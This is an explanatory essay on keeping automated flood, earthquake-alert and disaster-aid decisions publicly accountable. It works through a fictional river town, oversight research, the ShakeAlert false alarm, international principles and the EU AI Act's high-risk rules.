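# Keeping automated decisions in disaster management accountable to the public

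## What automated decision support does in emergencies and who answers for it

Automated decision support is software that forecasts, classifies, ranks or recommends as part of a decision that an official makes or could make. Emergency agencies use it to forecast floods, rank emergency calls, map damage from satellite images and work out whom to warn or help first. Some systems also make automated decisions, meaning they send an alert or release a payment without a person approving that specific action. These uses are part of disaster risk reduction, the work of preventing new disaster risk, reducing existing risk and preparing for the risk that remains.

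International bodies ask that such technology be human-centred, serve the public good and include everyone. After a flood, a resident is likely to ask a more specific question, such as who decided that their street would get no warning, and why. Answering that requires knowing where an agency uses the software in its work and who is involved.

### From the river gauge to the aid payment

In a fictional river town of 20,000 people, about 3,000 residents and a care home are on low ground behind an embankment. Two gauges upstream measure the water level every fifteen minutes. A forecasting model that the town rents from a vendor combines these readings with rainfall forecasts to give the probability that the river will top the embankment in the next 24 hours. Dublin is about to pilot a similar system. According to The Irish Times' *The most valuable thing we can give people is time* (2026),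 developers used a decade of city council data to build a system that gives alerts up to 21 hours before severe weather. Costa (2026), in *New AI early warning system for major floods to pilot in Dublin*, gives the range as 13 to 21 hours and says the council wants this notice for its staff and response teams.

A forecaster at a regional flood centre reads a model's output and passes it to the town. A second program combines the forecast with terrain data and the housing register to produce a risk map, which colours each street by the expected depth of water. The map shows houses but not whether someone inside is unable to manage the stairs. SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025), a review by European science academies for the European Commission, describes a similar gap in satellite images, which may show how far a flood extends without showing how many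 people lack safe drinking water.

The software uses the map to recommend evacuating the care home first, then the three streets nearest the river. Fraunhofer's *An AI-Driven Platform to Better Protect the Public* (2026) describes a dashboard under development for this step, which should combine data from many sources for public agencies and local governments. Up to this point the software is only advisory, and the mayor decides whether to sign the evacuation order.

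The alert works differently because the software sends it without needing approval. If the water at the upper gauge passes a set level, the system sends a warning to every phone on the low ground unless the town's duty officer cancels within ten minutes. That level is a trigger, a threshold agreed in advance that starts an action. A higher trigger releases cash to households registered for aid, also without anyone's approval. Aid organisations have already tied payments to triggers. In a 2022 pilot in Nigeria, the International Rescue Committee (IRC) paid 725 households the equivalent of US$450 each when a flood platform's readings crossed its risk thresholds. GiveDirectly, a charity that gives people cash, designed its own Nigerian triggers from Google's flood forecasts and local leaders' knowledge, and paid 4,600 people.

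The distinction between software that advises and software that acts is less clear in practice than on paper. Bittle (2026), in *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?*, describes a county emergency manager who published a graphic of where Hurricane Isaias might bring a "sting jet" of high winds to the Alabama coast. The manager had made the graphic with a chatbot, and it was wrong. Although a person published it, the public still received a machine's mistake under an official's name. Bittle reports that most agencies forbid staff to use generative AI, but experts think the practice is already widespread.

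### Who must explain, and to whom

Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Public accountability in emergencies therefore means that an official or agency has to explain and justify its decisions to such a forum.

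The definition excludes much of what is called accountability. If the town publishes its forecasting code, that is transparency, which may help a forum but does not create one. If it consults residents before buying the system, that is participation, which Bovens treats separately because accountability concerns what somebody has already done. But consequences need not be fines or dismissals. Ombudsmen in many countries cannot punish anyone, yet they often secure redress for affected people by getting a decision corrected or compensation paid.

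The mayor of the river town must answer to several forums. The council and the voters can ask about anything. A court will ask whether the order was lawful, and an auditor whether the software was worth its price. The forecaster may also have to answer to professional peers. Residents' associations can demand explanations too, but Bovens doubts that such groups usually have the power to judge and sanction, which a full forum needs.

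A forum has the opposite difficulty, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. Suppose the river tops the embankment and no warning goes out. The vendor that built the model will say that it sells probabilities and doesn't decide on evacuations. The forecaster passed on the model's output. The council chose the trigger three years ago, and half of its members have since left. The mayor signed what the experts recommended. Each of these accounts may be true, and the resident still doesn't learn who is responsible. Northumberland's flood-warning pilot also divides the work. The Local Government Association's *Northumberland County Council- FloodAI, using AI to detect flash floods* describes a project run by the council, in which the engineering firm Arup drafts the warning messages with local people, and volunteers watch the water and spread the word. This arrangement probably makes for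 better warnings, but it also means that a misleading one has at least three possible sources.

Bovens lists four ways for a forum to assign responsibility within an organisation. It can treat the organisation as one actor, make the person at the top answer for everybody, hold every member liable for the whole, or judge each individual by their own contribution. Holding the town or the mayor responsible is quick. Holding every member liable would be unjust to the clerk who keeps the housing register. Judging individual contributions is fairest but needs the most evidence, because it depends on a record of who saw which output and when. None of the four covers the vendor, which is outside the public organisation, and the town can demand an explanation from it only as far as the contract or the law allows.

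A false alarm in the United States suggests that full automation does not make accountability simpler, even though fewer people touch the decision. On 4 December 2025 ShakeAlert, the earthquake warning system of the US Geological Survey (USGS), issued an alert for a magnitude-5.9 earthquake in Nevada that had not happened. Phones in the San Francisco Bay area, some 180 miles away, received instructions to take cover, according to KSL's *USGS says Nevada quake report was false, blaming automatic system's error*. FOX 5 DC's *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website* quotes ShakeAlert's chief scientist calling the system "fully automated". The Washington Times (2025) reprinted a remark by the head of ShakeAlert's operations team that "nobody dropped the ball".

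The remark seems a fair description of that morning, but as an account to the public it stops too early, because people had designed the checks that let the alert through. According to the preliminary findings in USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026), the processing centre misread data from five seismometers as an earthquake. Faulty communications had corrupted the readings from three of them, a fourth had malfunctioned, and the fifth had picked up city noise. The existing safeguards against such signals were insufficient. An agency can explain and justify its safeguards, and a forum had by then asked USGS to do so. Six days after the alert, five members of Congress sent the USGS director a letter, *USGS Earthquake Alert Inquiry* (Mullin, Swalwell and colleagues, 2025), asking why the stations had reported shaking, what safeguards applied, how the agency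 was working with state and local officials, and what criteria decide whether an alert goes out. The January findings cover the first question and part of the second. The case clearly shows explanation and questioning, but judgement and consequences are harder to find.

### In, on and out of the loop

Human oversight means that a person can understand, question, override or stop a system, and the EU's AI Act requires it for some emergency software. SAPEA distinguishes three arrangements, and the river town has all of them. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action before it happens, as the mayor does with the evacuation order. With a human on the loop, the system acts within set limits while a person watches and can intervene, as with the phone alert and its ten-minute window. The cash payment runs with the human out of the loop because no one routinely watches it, although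 someone could still switch off the whole scheme.

SAPEA's review gives little support for ranking these levels of control from safest to most dangerous. The reviewers found no evidence yet on which level suits which task in crisis management. Approval protects people only as far as the approver can understand and question the advice, and someone monitoring the system has to notice that something is wrong before stepping in.

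Part of the reason for doubt is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other information shows that it is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms of this error, acting on bad advice and overlooking problems that the system has failed to flag. In the river town, the duty officer might let an alert go out because a gauge has stuck. The officer might also trust a map that is still green and dismiss a farmer who calls to say that the water is in his yard.

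How common this is depends heavily on the person and the task. In the experiment reported in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public followed incorrect AI advice in 9% of trials and cadets at the West Point military academy did so in 3.9%. The experiment measured only the first kind of error, so it does not cover the farmer's phone call. The safety report cites a randomised trial with 2,784 participants, who corrected an AI's wrong suggestions less often when correcting took extra effort. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four that found none all had experts doing tasks from their own work, while many of the other nine relied on online workers with no stake in the answer. A trained officer may well do better than the figures above suggest.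 It is unsettled whether hurry makes the bias worse. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work with AI, finds the earlier evidence mixed and suggests that the effect depends on the task.

Reliable software can also make the problem worse, because the people watching it have good reason to turn their attention elsewhere. After a long run without trouble, they may develop what psychologists call "learned carelessness". ShakeAlert had sent more than 170 alerts since 2019 before its first false one, so anyone assigned to check them would have gone years without finding a false alert.

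### The duty officer at 3 a.m.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) draws on computer science, law, philosophy and psychology to argue that effective oversight requires an overseer with the power to intervene, access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Suppose the upper gauge passes the trigger level at 3 a.m., and the forecast gives a 60% chance of flooding by eight. The duty officer is asleep at home when her laptop sounds, and the alert will go out at 3:10.

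Her cancel button may give her less power than it seems to. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. Her button is one if the system hands the message to the phone networks at three and pressing the button only clears her screen. A working button would let her stop a false alarm (a warning with no event), but it would not help with a miss (an event with no warning). If the gauge sticks at a low reading, no alert will come up for her to cancel, and she has no button that sends one.

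The operator's screen shows a red map and a percentage. She would also need to know whether the second gauge agrees, how old the last reading is and what will happen if she cancels. The ShakeAlert failure began in the communications between stations and processing centres, which someone who saw only a magnitude and a place could not have guessed. Sterz and colleagues require only enough knowledge to choose an action that lowers the risk. She might get that by calling the regional forecaster, provided someone answers.

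Self-control, in their sense, is the ability to decide what to do and then do it. They count a worker who hits a stop button by reflex as self-controlled, so speed alone does not destroy it. Severe lack of sleep can destroy it, and so can a job so dull that the mind wanders. An officer on her fifth night on call, after a year of quiet nights, is at risk of losing it for both reasons.

Suppose the town requires a written report when an official cancels an alert, but not when she lets it go out. Though she presumably means well, letting it go out is then the easier choice. Sterz and colleagues warn that having to explain decisions, which can make people more attentive, can also discourage them from overriding a system if only overrides require an explanation. The town could remove this imbalance by asking for the same two lines of reasons for either decision.

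A conscientious officer may therefore fail three of the four tests through no fault of her own. Sterz and colleagues argue that power, knowledge and self-control together make a person morally responsible, but they caution against reading this as a legal rule. On that view, an officer who lacked them was not responsible for the alert, even if the log has her name on it. A forum can still summon her, and she is easier to find than the people who chose a ten-minute window and a trigger that reads one gauge. Oversight can be more or less effective, though, and most of the repairs are ordinary: a staffed night shift, a trigger that reads both gauges, training with deliberately faulty outputs, and time to form her own view before the map appears.

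### What sets emergencies apart

Many examples in the literature on oversight come from hiring, university admissions and the courts, where a reviewer can often postpone a doubtful case until the next day. Flash floods, however, typically arrive within six hours of heavy rain (Zlydenko and Cohen, 2026, *Protecting cities with AI-driven flash flood forecasting*), and an earthquake warning is useful for only seconds. USGS wants better checks on false alerts but has to keep detection extremely fast. When there is no time for a person to approve an action, people have to exercise their judgement beforehand, when they design the checks and set the trigger.

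Disasters are also rare, so models have few examples to learn from. SAPEA adds that a changing climate makes old data a worse guide to new events, and that models can be overconfident in those conditions. Zlydenko and Cohen, who work at Google, had no historical record of urban flash floods to train on, so their team used a language model to extract past floods from news reports. Each forecast covers a square of 20 by 20 kilometres, large enough to contain the whole river town, both hill and low ground. On the same grid, they estimated that official US flash-flood warnings caught 22% of floods, and that 44% of the warnings matched a recorded flood. They say the second figure is too low because many floods never make the news, and they tested the warnings against a record built for their own model. The comparison still gives an idea of how often a competent service can be wrong. Rarity also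 makes it harder for the forum to judge forecasts. If a forecast gave a 60% chance of flooding and the river stayed within its banks, that one night cannot show whether the forecast was bad.

A hiring panel in doubt can usually wait with little risk to anyone's safety, but a duty officer may cause harm whether she sends an alert or holds it back. If she cancels the alert to see the next gauge reading, 3,000 people may sleep through the time they needed to leave. If she lets it go out and the gauge has stuck, frail people from the care home may be out on a wet road at night for no reason. Forecasts can also send aid money to the wrong places. In Mozambique, GiveDirectly tried to pay people days ahead of severe floods based on a Google forecast, but the severe floods did not occur where it paid. It could not respond in the villages hit hardest, although 90% of the people it did pay had lived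 through a significant flood in the previous year. GiveDirectly concluded that it needed more than one trigger and more freedom over where to respond. How many false alarms a town should accept to avoid one missed flood depends partly on arithmetic and partly on whose losses count, and a duty officer with ten minutes to decide at 3 a.m. does not have time to settle either.

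## What human-centredness, public good and inclusiveness require

Governments, UN bodies and researchers have been publishing general principles for technology in disasters for more than a decade. Most call for technology that puts people first, benefits the public and leaves nobody out. Hardly anyone objects to these aims, partly because each can mean several things. An agency may therefore meet an aim in one sense and fail it in another without noticing.

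None of the main documents sets out the three principles together. The closest match is a list of seven requirements for trustworthy AI, which an EU expert group drew up and SAPEA presents to emergency managers. The requirements are human oversight, safety, privacy, transparency, fairness, social and environmental well-being, and accountability. They include something similar to each of the three principles under another name.

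The oldest document is the Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction, which UN member states adopted in 2015 as their plan up to 2030. Each state accepts the primary responsibility for reducing disaster risk, and the states agreed to build "people-centred" warning systems, which means developing them with their users, fitting them to users' needs and sending warnings through more channels. Advice on machine learning came later, and some of the most detailed is in the World Bank and GFDRR's *Responsible AI for Disaster Risk Management* (2021). In 2020 GFDRR, a disaster facility that the Bank manages, brought together the specialists who produced it. *Transforming disaster risk reduction with AI and big data* (Chun, Octavianti and colleagues, 2024) applies five principles from a British policy paper to disasters: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and contestability (people's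 ability to dispute what a system has produced).

### Human-centred for whom

For a software designer, a human-centred system is one that its users can work with. SAPEA wants AI tools that a range of practitioners can use in the field. In the river town the user is the duty officer, and a fair test is whether she can find the age of the last gauge reading at 3 a.m. The World Bank group also recommends human-centred design, but its reason is that a system may work well and still miss the most pressing problems of the people it should help. It calls the remedy a "user needs assessment", although the person using the system is rarely the person in the flooded house. A vendor could carry out such an assessment by interviewing only the town's staff.

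Human-centredness can also mean that a person stays in control. The EU list includes keeping a human in the loop for critical crisis decisions, and Chun and colleagues want a responsible scientist or technical manager to take the final decision to issue an early warning. Read strictly, their rule forbids the river town's phone alert, which goes out unless the officer cancels it. The rule is at least possible for floods, which they were writing about. It would rule out ShakeAlert for earthquakes, because the shaking would arrive before a scientist could review the warning. A duty that covers both hazards has to be looser. Under such a duty, a named person either approves each message or approves in advance the limits within which the software sends it, and this applies to every kind of alert.

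Kamal Kishore, who heads the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), is mainly concerned with residents. In his July 2025 essay *We can – and must – harness the power of AI*, he argues that people at risk need "agency to act – and not just to be analyzed". *AI Standards for Global Impact* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, similarly uses "human-centred AI for disaster management" to mean empowering communities. SAPEA is more practical, saying that agencies should tell communities when a programme uses AI, consult them, act on their feedback and let them opt out of purely automated decisions.

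Opting out of an automated decision is harder to imagine in a flood than for a cash payment. A resident can turn off phone alerts, but if she leaves the ranking that decides which street gets help first, she loses her place in it. Being able to ask a person to review the ranking would help her more, because the map doesn't show that her mother can't manage the stairs.

### Benefit to the public, and access for the public

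Kishore wants support for "public-good" AI models, trained to meet the priority needs of vulnerable regions. "Public good" here means public benefit, and somebody has to decide how to measure it. The World Bank group illustrates the difficulty with an invented country, DisasterLand, which ranks its protection projects by cost and benefit and uses property values to calculate the benefit. Suppose two flood walls cost the same, but one would save ten houses worth €500,000 each and the other thirty houses worth €100,000 each. The first wall would rank higher, with a benefit of €5 million against €3 million, although the second would protect three times as many households. The poorer district would still flood even if a model estimated both benefits perfectly.

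On a more modest reading, public benefit requires new software to do better than whatever it replaces. In another of the group's scenarios, the board of a water authority wants to see AI, so the manager hires data scientists. After years of work, their system still does no better than the old models. The manager puts it into service anyway to justify the hiring, and it misses a large flood. The story is fictional, but the pressure in it seems believable. Before retiring a model, an agency should have to show that the new one does better on past floods that its developers did not use. This duty would have kept the manager's system out of service. Benefits also have to be weighed against environmental impact. SAPEA found no data on this impact for AI in crisis management and recommends that agencies log how much energy their systems consume.

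Economists use "public good" more narrowly, to mean something that is hard to withhold from anyone and that one person can use without leaving less for others. A published flood forecast comes close. The World Bank group supports open data and open-source software "where possible and appropriate", and IRDR's *Advancing Science for Disaster Risk Reduction Towards 2030 and Beyond* (2026), a statement from an international research programme, calls for sharing critical information as widely as possible with officials, insurers and the public. Governments have been more cautious. In November 2026 India and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) agreed to share satellite, seismic and weather data, but only voluntarily and within national law, according to IANS's *India and ASEAN agree to enhance cooperation on early warning systems* (2026).

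Openness can work against the public good, so some caution is reasonable. The World Bank group describes engineers who show a satellite picture of a riverside community at a public briefing. Although they have removed the location data, fighters in a local conflict recognise the landscape. The group also imagines a city that publishes detailed flood maps and invites comments. Owners who fear for the value of their homes contest the maps, and many maps go out of date during the long reviews. Challenging official decisions is part of public accountability, but in this case some of the harm falls on other residents.

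### Equal accuracy, reach and a say

Inclusiveness can depend on the model itself. In the World Bank group's fictional example, an earthquake strikes Null Island and experts train software to find damaged buildings, but most of their sharp pre-earthquake images show the centre of the capital. The software therefore undercounts damage in villages and informal settlements, and the capital receives too much of the aid. The overall success rate of such a model can still look respectable. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the earthquake wrecks 800 homes in the capital and 200 in the villages, and the model finds 90% of those in the capital but only 40% of those in the villages. It has found 800 of the 1,000 homes, so its developer can truthfully report a success rate of 80%. If aid is divided according to the homes found, the villages get a tenth of the money despite having a fifth of the damage.

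Lee, Comes and colleagues (2026), in *Roadmap Toward Responsible AI in Crisis Resilience and Management*, suggest measuring gaps of this kind by comparing how much help reaches different areas and population groups. They say current models tend to neglect these gaps because researchers have not yet formalised fairness and equity in a way that developers can build into crisis software, so the software maximises efficiency instead. Equal accuracy may not be enough, because Lee and colleagues also want crisis systems to reduce the disproportionate harm that vulnerable people suffer. They point out that during the COVID-19 pandemic officials relied on models of infections and hospital capacity, while the poorest households lost the most income and school closures set back disadvantaged children most. A model can predict infections accurately in every district and still omit those losses.

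An accurate warning helps only the people who receive it. Chun and colleagues list low-income, immigrant, elderly and disabled residents among those who may struggle to get information in a disaster. The river town's alert goes to every phone on the low ground, but it may not reach people without one. UNDRR's *Strategic Framework 2026-2030* includes a commitment to "leaving no one behind". Taken literally, this would require an agency to count the people who got no warning, which most agencies would find harder than counting the messages they sent.

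Reaching everyone also requires personal data. The planners of Null Island's capital prepare an evacuation using population figures that omit disability and phone records that omit age and sex. The World Bank group warns that such plans often treat everybody as an able-bodied adult man. Collecting the missing details could correct this, but a list of residents who can't manage stairs would be useful to burglars as well as rescue teams. The group accepts that protecting privacy can make bias worse.

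Inclusiveness can also mean giving people a say in the decision. UNDRR's *Tech4DRR* (2025), a report on disaster technology, notes that developing countries rarely help design the tools they later buy. UNDRR wants people in hazard-prone places to develop technology with its makers, and it values simple methods such as community data collection and warnings that draw on Indigenous knowledge. The World Bank group would involve residents in collecting and checking a model's training data, and would help them challenge a project when necessary.

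Two of the groups behind these principles did not go that far. The World Bank group held seven online meetings with an average of 17 participants, all experts from international organisations, non-profits, universities and companies. Lee and colleagues drew on 13 specialists, twelve from humanitarian bodies, disaster agencies or companies and one from academia. Expert drafting is a normal way to begin, but it means that these texts mostly describe residents as specialists imagine them.

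### Duties that an auditor could check

Each meaning can become a duty with a corresponding record. The table states these duties for the river town. They are an interpretation of the principles, and no international body has adopted them in this form.

| Principle | Meaning | Who owes what to whom | Record that would show a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-centred | Staff can use it | The vendor owes the duty officer a screen that she can operate alone at night | A test log with no trial by real officers, or with serious faults still open at launch |
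| Human-centred | A person controls it | The mayor owes residents a named person who approves each action or has approved its limits | An alert or payment in the log with no name behind it |
| Human-centred | It serves those affected | The town owes residents notice that software ranks them, and a human review on request | Requests for review with no reasoned reply |
| Public good | It benefits the public | The town owes taxpayers evidence that the new model beats the old one | Missing or worse results on past floods |
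| Public good | The public can use and inspect it | The town owes the public its data, methods and test results, or a reason for withholding them | Unpublished items with no reason on file |
| Inclusive | It works equally well for everyone | The vendor owes the town error rates for each district | A gap between districts that nobody has explained or corrected |
| Inclusive | It reaches everyone | The town owes each household at risk a warning that it can receive | Households on the housing register with no working channel |
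| Inclusive | People have a say | The council owes residents an answer to their objections before it buys | Objections in the consultation file with no answer |

Most of these duties make sense for older methods too. Some members of the World Bank group wondered whether they were holding AI to a higher standard than traditional disaster work, which also uses biased data and often leaves residents out for lack of money. The group responded by raising the standard for both. A council that demands error rates by district from its AI vendor should ask the regional forecasters for the same figures.

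The records would show if a town had never tested its alert, but not if it had run every test and still set the trigger badly. They are also of little use unless someone is responsible for reading them. SAPEA lists several ways for an agency to demonstrate that its AI does no harm, including impact assessments that focus on vulnerable groups, bias audits and a written weighing of benefits against risks, but an agency could produce and file all of these without anyone reading them.

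### Who is named and who is not

Accountability, in Bovens's sense, needs somebody who must explain and a forum that can judge the explanation. The Sendai Framework identifies who must explain by giving states the primary responsibility. Raju and da Costa (2018), in *Governance in the Sendai*, counted only two uses of "accountability" in the Framework's main text and eight of "governance". They found that the Framework encourages compliance through incentives and voluntary monitoring, and was never meant to hold anyone directly to account.

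Private sources of information are sometimes faster and more accurate than official warnings, and Kishore expects them to weaken the state's exclusive authority to order people out of a cyclone's path. Even so, Kishore is firm that authorities must remain responsible for making the best possible decision, whether they have a lot of data or very little. Kishore leaves open who would judge the authorities and what a family could do after a bad decision.

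India and ASEAN went further, at least on paper, in their November 2026 statement. IANS's *India, ASEAN commit to ethical use of AI in disaster management* (2026) quotes their promise to promote "safe, responsible and ethical" AI in risk assessment, early warning and response coordination. They also made ASEAN's disaster committee and its Indian counterparts responsible for finding concrete activities and reporting on progress. But the reports go through existing intergovernmental channels, which are of little use to a resident with a complaint.

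The governments have named bodies without setting out remedies, which appear mostly in the experts' texts. The World Bank group recommends a formal appeal with human review, the fullest possible disclosure of technical information and, in some cases, redress. It admits that an appeal may fail because nobody can establish whether the decision was correct. Chun and colleagues want clear routes for disputing harmful results, especially missed hazards, and suggest human review or retraining the system on new data. SAPEA treats redress for harmful errors as part of accountability. None of the three names the court, ombudsman or office that would hear the case, and Chun and colleagues leave the assignment of liability to lawyers and social scientists.

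Other texts set out aims without making anyone responsible for them. UNDRR's *Tech4DRR* calls for joint development but names no institution that must arrange it. IRDR wants AI to help with "response prioritization", which includes deciding whom to help first, and also wants attention to the most marginalised people. But it doesn't require anyone to explain the resulting order to the people ranked lowest.

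### An accurate model that nobody may inspect

Suppose a vendor offers the river town a model that catches more floods than the regional centre's, but refuses to reveal how it works. In deciding whether to buy it, the town would have to weigh the public benefit against the lack of openness.

The town should first ask what evidence shows that the vendor's model catches more floods. The World Bank group warns that outsiders find disaster models hard to judge, and that decades may pass before a large event exposes a bad one. In its hypothetical example, a start-up keeps its technology secret for commercial reasons. When the system misses a disaster, the company blames the uncertainty in all such models, and only a second missed disaster discredits it. The town could test the vendor's model on old floods without access to the code. But a fair test needs floods that the developers did not train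 on, and only the vendor knows which those are. The town therefore needs some disclosure from the vendor even to establish that the model is accurate.

A model can also make accurate predictions for the wrong reasons. In another scenario from the same group, an insurer has no data on roofs, and its model relies on cooking fuel without the company fully realising it. Poorer households in that country tend to cook with gas and to have weaker roofs, so the shortcut works for a time. Then a property firm notices that electric cookers lower its premiums, so it replaces its cookers and leaves the roofs as they are. An auditor who had checked only the model's past accuracy would have missed its reliance on cooking fuel.

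Publishing the code would not always solve this, because a machine-learning model can be public and still be impossible to explain. The World Bank group imagines two neighbouring towns that disagree about a dike. Each town has its own model of how the dike would affect flooding downstream, but neither town's modellers can explain their results to the other's. The town that fears the extra water then blocks the dike.

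How much secrecy the river town can accept probably depends on how it uses the output. Residents mainly need a flood alert to be accurate and to give them enough time to leave, and the council can judge both from a record of hits and misses in each district. A decision against one household needs more than a good record. In the World Bank group's Disasterland, software selects flood-prone homes for the government to buy. Some owners who have lived there all their lives have to go, while neighbours in seemingly similar situations may stay, and the government cannot explain why. Knowing that the software is right 95% of the time would do little to reassure those owners. The group suggests using traditional methods for the sensitive steps and machine learning for others. The town might therefore accept a secret model for predicting the height of the river but insist on a published rule for deciding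 which street leaves first.

### Can principles this general bind anyone?

The phrase "safe, responsible and ethical" does not help a duty officer judge whether to cancel an automated decision, and few agencies would describe their own systems as irresponsible. Lee and colleagues make a similar criticism of the World Bank report, which they say addresses key concerns such as bias and privacy but offers no systematic way to scrutinise them. Chun and colleagues concede that principles leave room for local judgement and do not establish concrete measures. They defend principles because the field is immature and needs flexibility, but they also end by asking how to turn them into enforceable regulations. The World Bank group had already written that "principles are not enough" and that people who suffer when things go wrong need a way to appeal.

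The usual reply is that principles take effect later, through laws, technical standards or contracts. Raju and da Costa think that the Sendai Framework might shape laws and policies in this way even though nobody can enforce it. *International Standards for AI in Disaster Management* (Kuglitsch, 2025) describes international standards as guidelines that become mandatory once countries adopt them into national law. The UN-backed initiative whose work it presents has taken up human-centric design, oversight and fail-safes, and open source as topics, so some of the principles' vocabulary is already on its way into more technical documents.

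This reply is plausible, but it still rests more on expectation than on results. In 2025, with five years of the Sendai Framework left, Switzerland was still stressing the need for "clear roles and responsibilities", according to a United Nations record of that year's discussions. Raju and da Costa cite two cases in which the European Court of Human Rights found that states should have acted to prevent a disaster, one over an explosion at an Istanbul rubbish dump that killed 39 people and the other over mudslides in Russia that killed eight. Both judgments had a firmer basis in a binding treaty.

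Contracts may be the quickest way to give the principles some force, because a town can write one without waiting for parliament. The International Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement (2026) is considering a similar approach for its own work. A background paper for a resolution on digital technology lists procurement, human-centred design and accountability to communities as existing practices to build on. The Movement's draft resolution (2026) calls for "principled and accountable use" from research and design to adoption.

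The river town could do the same on a small scale. Its next contract could require error rates for each district, a list of the floods in the training data, a test with real duty officers and access for an outside auditor. Previously the vendor could say that it only sold probabilities. Now it would have to give the town specific answers, and the council could withhold payment if it didn't. A resident whose street got no warning is not a party to that contract, so she would still need a public body with the power to hear her complaint.

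## Laws and administrative rules that turn the principles into duties

A public body needs a rule to apply before it can judge the resident's complaint. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the most detailed attempt to supply one. It sets strict duties for a limited list of uses that it classes as high-risk, two of which matter in disasters. The Act may help the resident less than she hoped, because the duties do not start until December 2027 and software that only forecasts floods is probably not on the list.

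### Two entries on a closed list

Annex III of the Act covers eight areas, including policing, education and public services, and names specific uses within each. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat the list as exhaustive, so a use that is missing from it escapes these duties however much harm it could do. (A separate route covers products such as medical devices.)

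Point 5(d) covers AI that evaluates and classifies emergency calls, dispatches police, firefighters or medical aid, prioritises their dispatch, or triages emergency patients. The Commission would count text and video messages as calls. It lets each member state decide who its first responders are, and suggests they may include organisations that carry out evacuations. Point 5(a), reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex I*, covers AI that assesses people's eligibility for "essential public assistance benefits and services", or that grants, reduces, revokes or reclaims them. It applies to public authorities and anyone acting on their behalf.

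High-risk systems are legal, but the provider, usually the company that develops the system, has to manage its risks, use suitable data, document how it works and make human oversight possible. The deployer, the agency that uses the system, has separate duties.

Both sets of duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Technical standards and national regulators were not ready, so the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the start for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the change took effect on 27 July 2026.

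A system already on the market in December 2027 has to comply only if its design changes significantly. This exemption covers all units of the same model, so a vendor that sells one before the deadline can keep selling identical ones afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The river town could therefore buy call-ranking software in 2027 and use it for almost three years before the high-risk duties applied. The EU's legislators justified the delay by the burden on companies and administrations, but callers would meanwhile face the risk that the duties were meant to reduce.

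### Four tools, step by step

The first step in classification is to determine whether the tool is an AI system. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* warns that some automated decision-making software is not. The next step is to check whether the provider's declared purpose is on the list of high-risk uses.

A listed system may still qualify for an exemption. *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives four grounds: the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or does preparatory work for an assessment. A system that profiles people does not qualify on any of these grounds.

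A listed use stays on the list even if a person makes the final decision, because the Commission reasons that human involvement cannot change what a system is for. Human involvement can help show that a task is only preparatory, but a provider cannot avoid the duties just by adding an instruction that someone must approve the output.

If the town's control room uses software that listens to emergency calls and moves the most urgent to the top of the queue, that software is high-risk. It counts as AI because it uses speech recognition and learned patterns, and its purpose is on the list of high-risk uses. The Commission also considers a tool high-risk if it only flags a waiting call as life-threatening and leaves the rest to the call-taker.

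On the Commission's reading, a program that transcribes a panicked caller's words and picks out keywords falls outside the high-risk list because it does not evaluate the call. The distinction is narrow, since one of the Commission's high-risk examples also detects keywords, but helps the call-taker judge severity. A call-taker who sees "not breathing" highlighted on the screen may react much as she would to a label marked "urgent".

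The Commission places general forecasting outside point 5(d) because it has no link to dispatching anyone. The town's rented flood-warning model does only general forecasting, so it falls outside too, even though a warning to 3,000 people may save more lives than a well-chosen ambulance.

Software can become high-risk if the vendor adds advice on where to send rescue crews. In one of the Commission's examples, software that predicts how a wildfire will spread is high-risk because it also gives a clear recommendation on allocating staff, even though people still decide. In another, software interprets flood or wildfire data so that commanders can position crews and equipment in advance. This use is also on the high-risk list, but the Commission exempts it as preparatory because analysts and the commander evaluate and confirm the result. Vendors will therefore have a reason to call their advice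 "preparatory intelligence", the Commission's term for the exempt kind. Those that claim the exemption must at least document why they think it applies and register the system, and a regulator can ask for their assessment.

After the flood, software produces a damage map by grading each building in a satellite image as intact, damaged or destroyed. A map made only to estimate the cost of rebuilding is not on the list. If commanders use the map to choose which street to search first, the closest example in the draft is a display of casualties' locations and body temperatures, which the Commission exempts because it arranges existing facts without evaluating them. Grading damage is a kind of evaluation, so the case for exempting the map is weaker.

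The map may also supply data to another program. The Commission treats linked programs as one system if together they influence a decision on the list, so a vendor cannot avoid the duties by selling the parts separately. If the damage grades help determine who gets public aid, the map becomes part of a high-risk system. The same reasoning could apply to the town's linked forecast, risk map and evacuation ranking if crews go out in the recommended order.

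The town uses an **aid-eligibility score**, based on household income and damage, to decide who receives emergency cash. The score falls under point 5(a) and is high-risk if the cash counts as "essential" assistance, which seems likely for food and shelter but less certain for a grant towards new carpets. No exemption is available because the score profiles people. A contractor that runs the score for the town is also covered. The same score would not be on the high-risk list if a charity used it to distribute its own donors' money, because the charity would not be acting for a public authority. Much of the automated disaster aid described so far came from charities.

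The town's phone alert and automatic cash payment each run on a fixed trigger, which probably does not count as AI. The Act may therefore not cover the only two actions in the river town that go ahead without anyone's approval.

Most of these answers rest on a document that Paul, Weiss (2026) still described as a draft in late July. The answer on flood forecasts is firmer, because point 5(d) itself mentions only calls, dispatch and triage.

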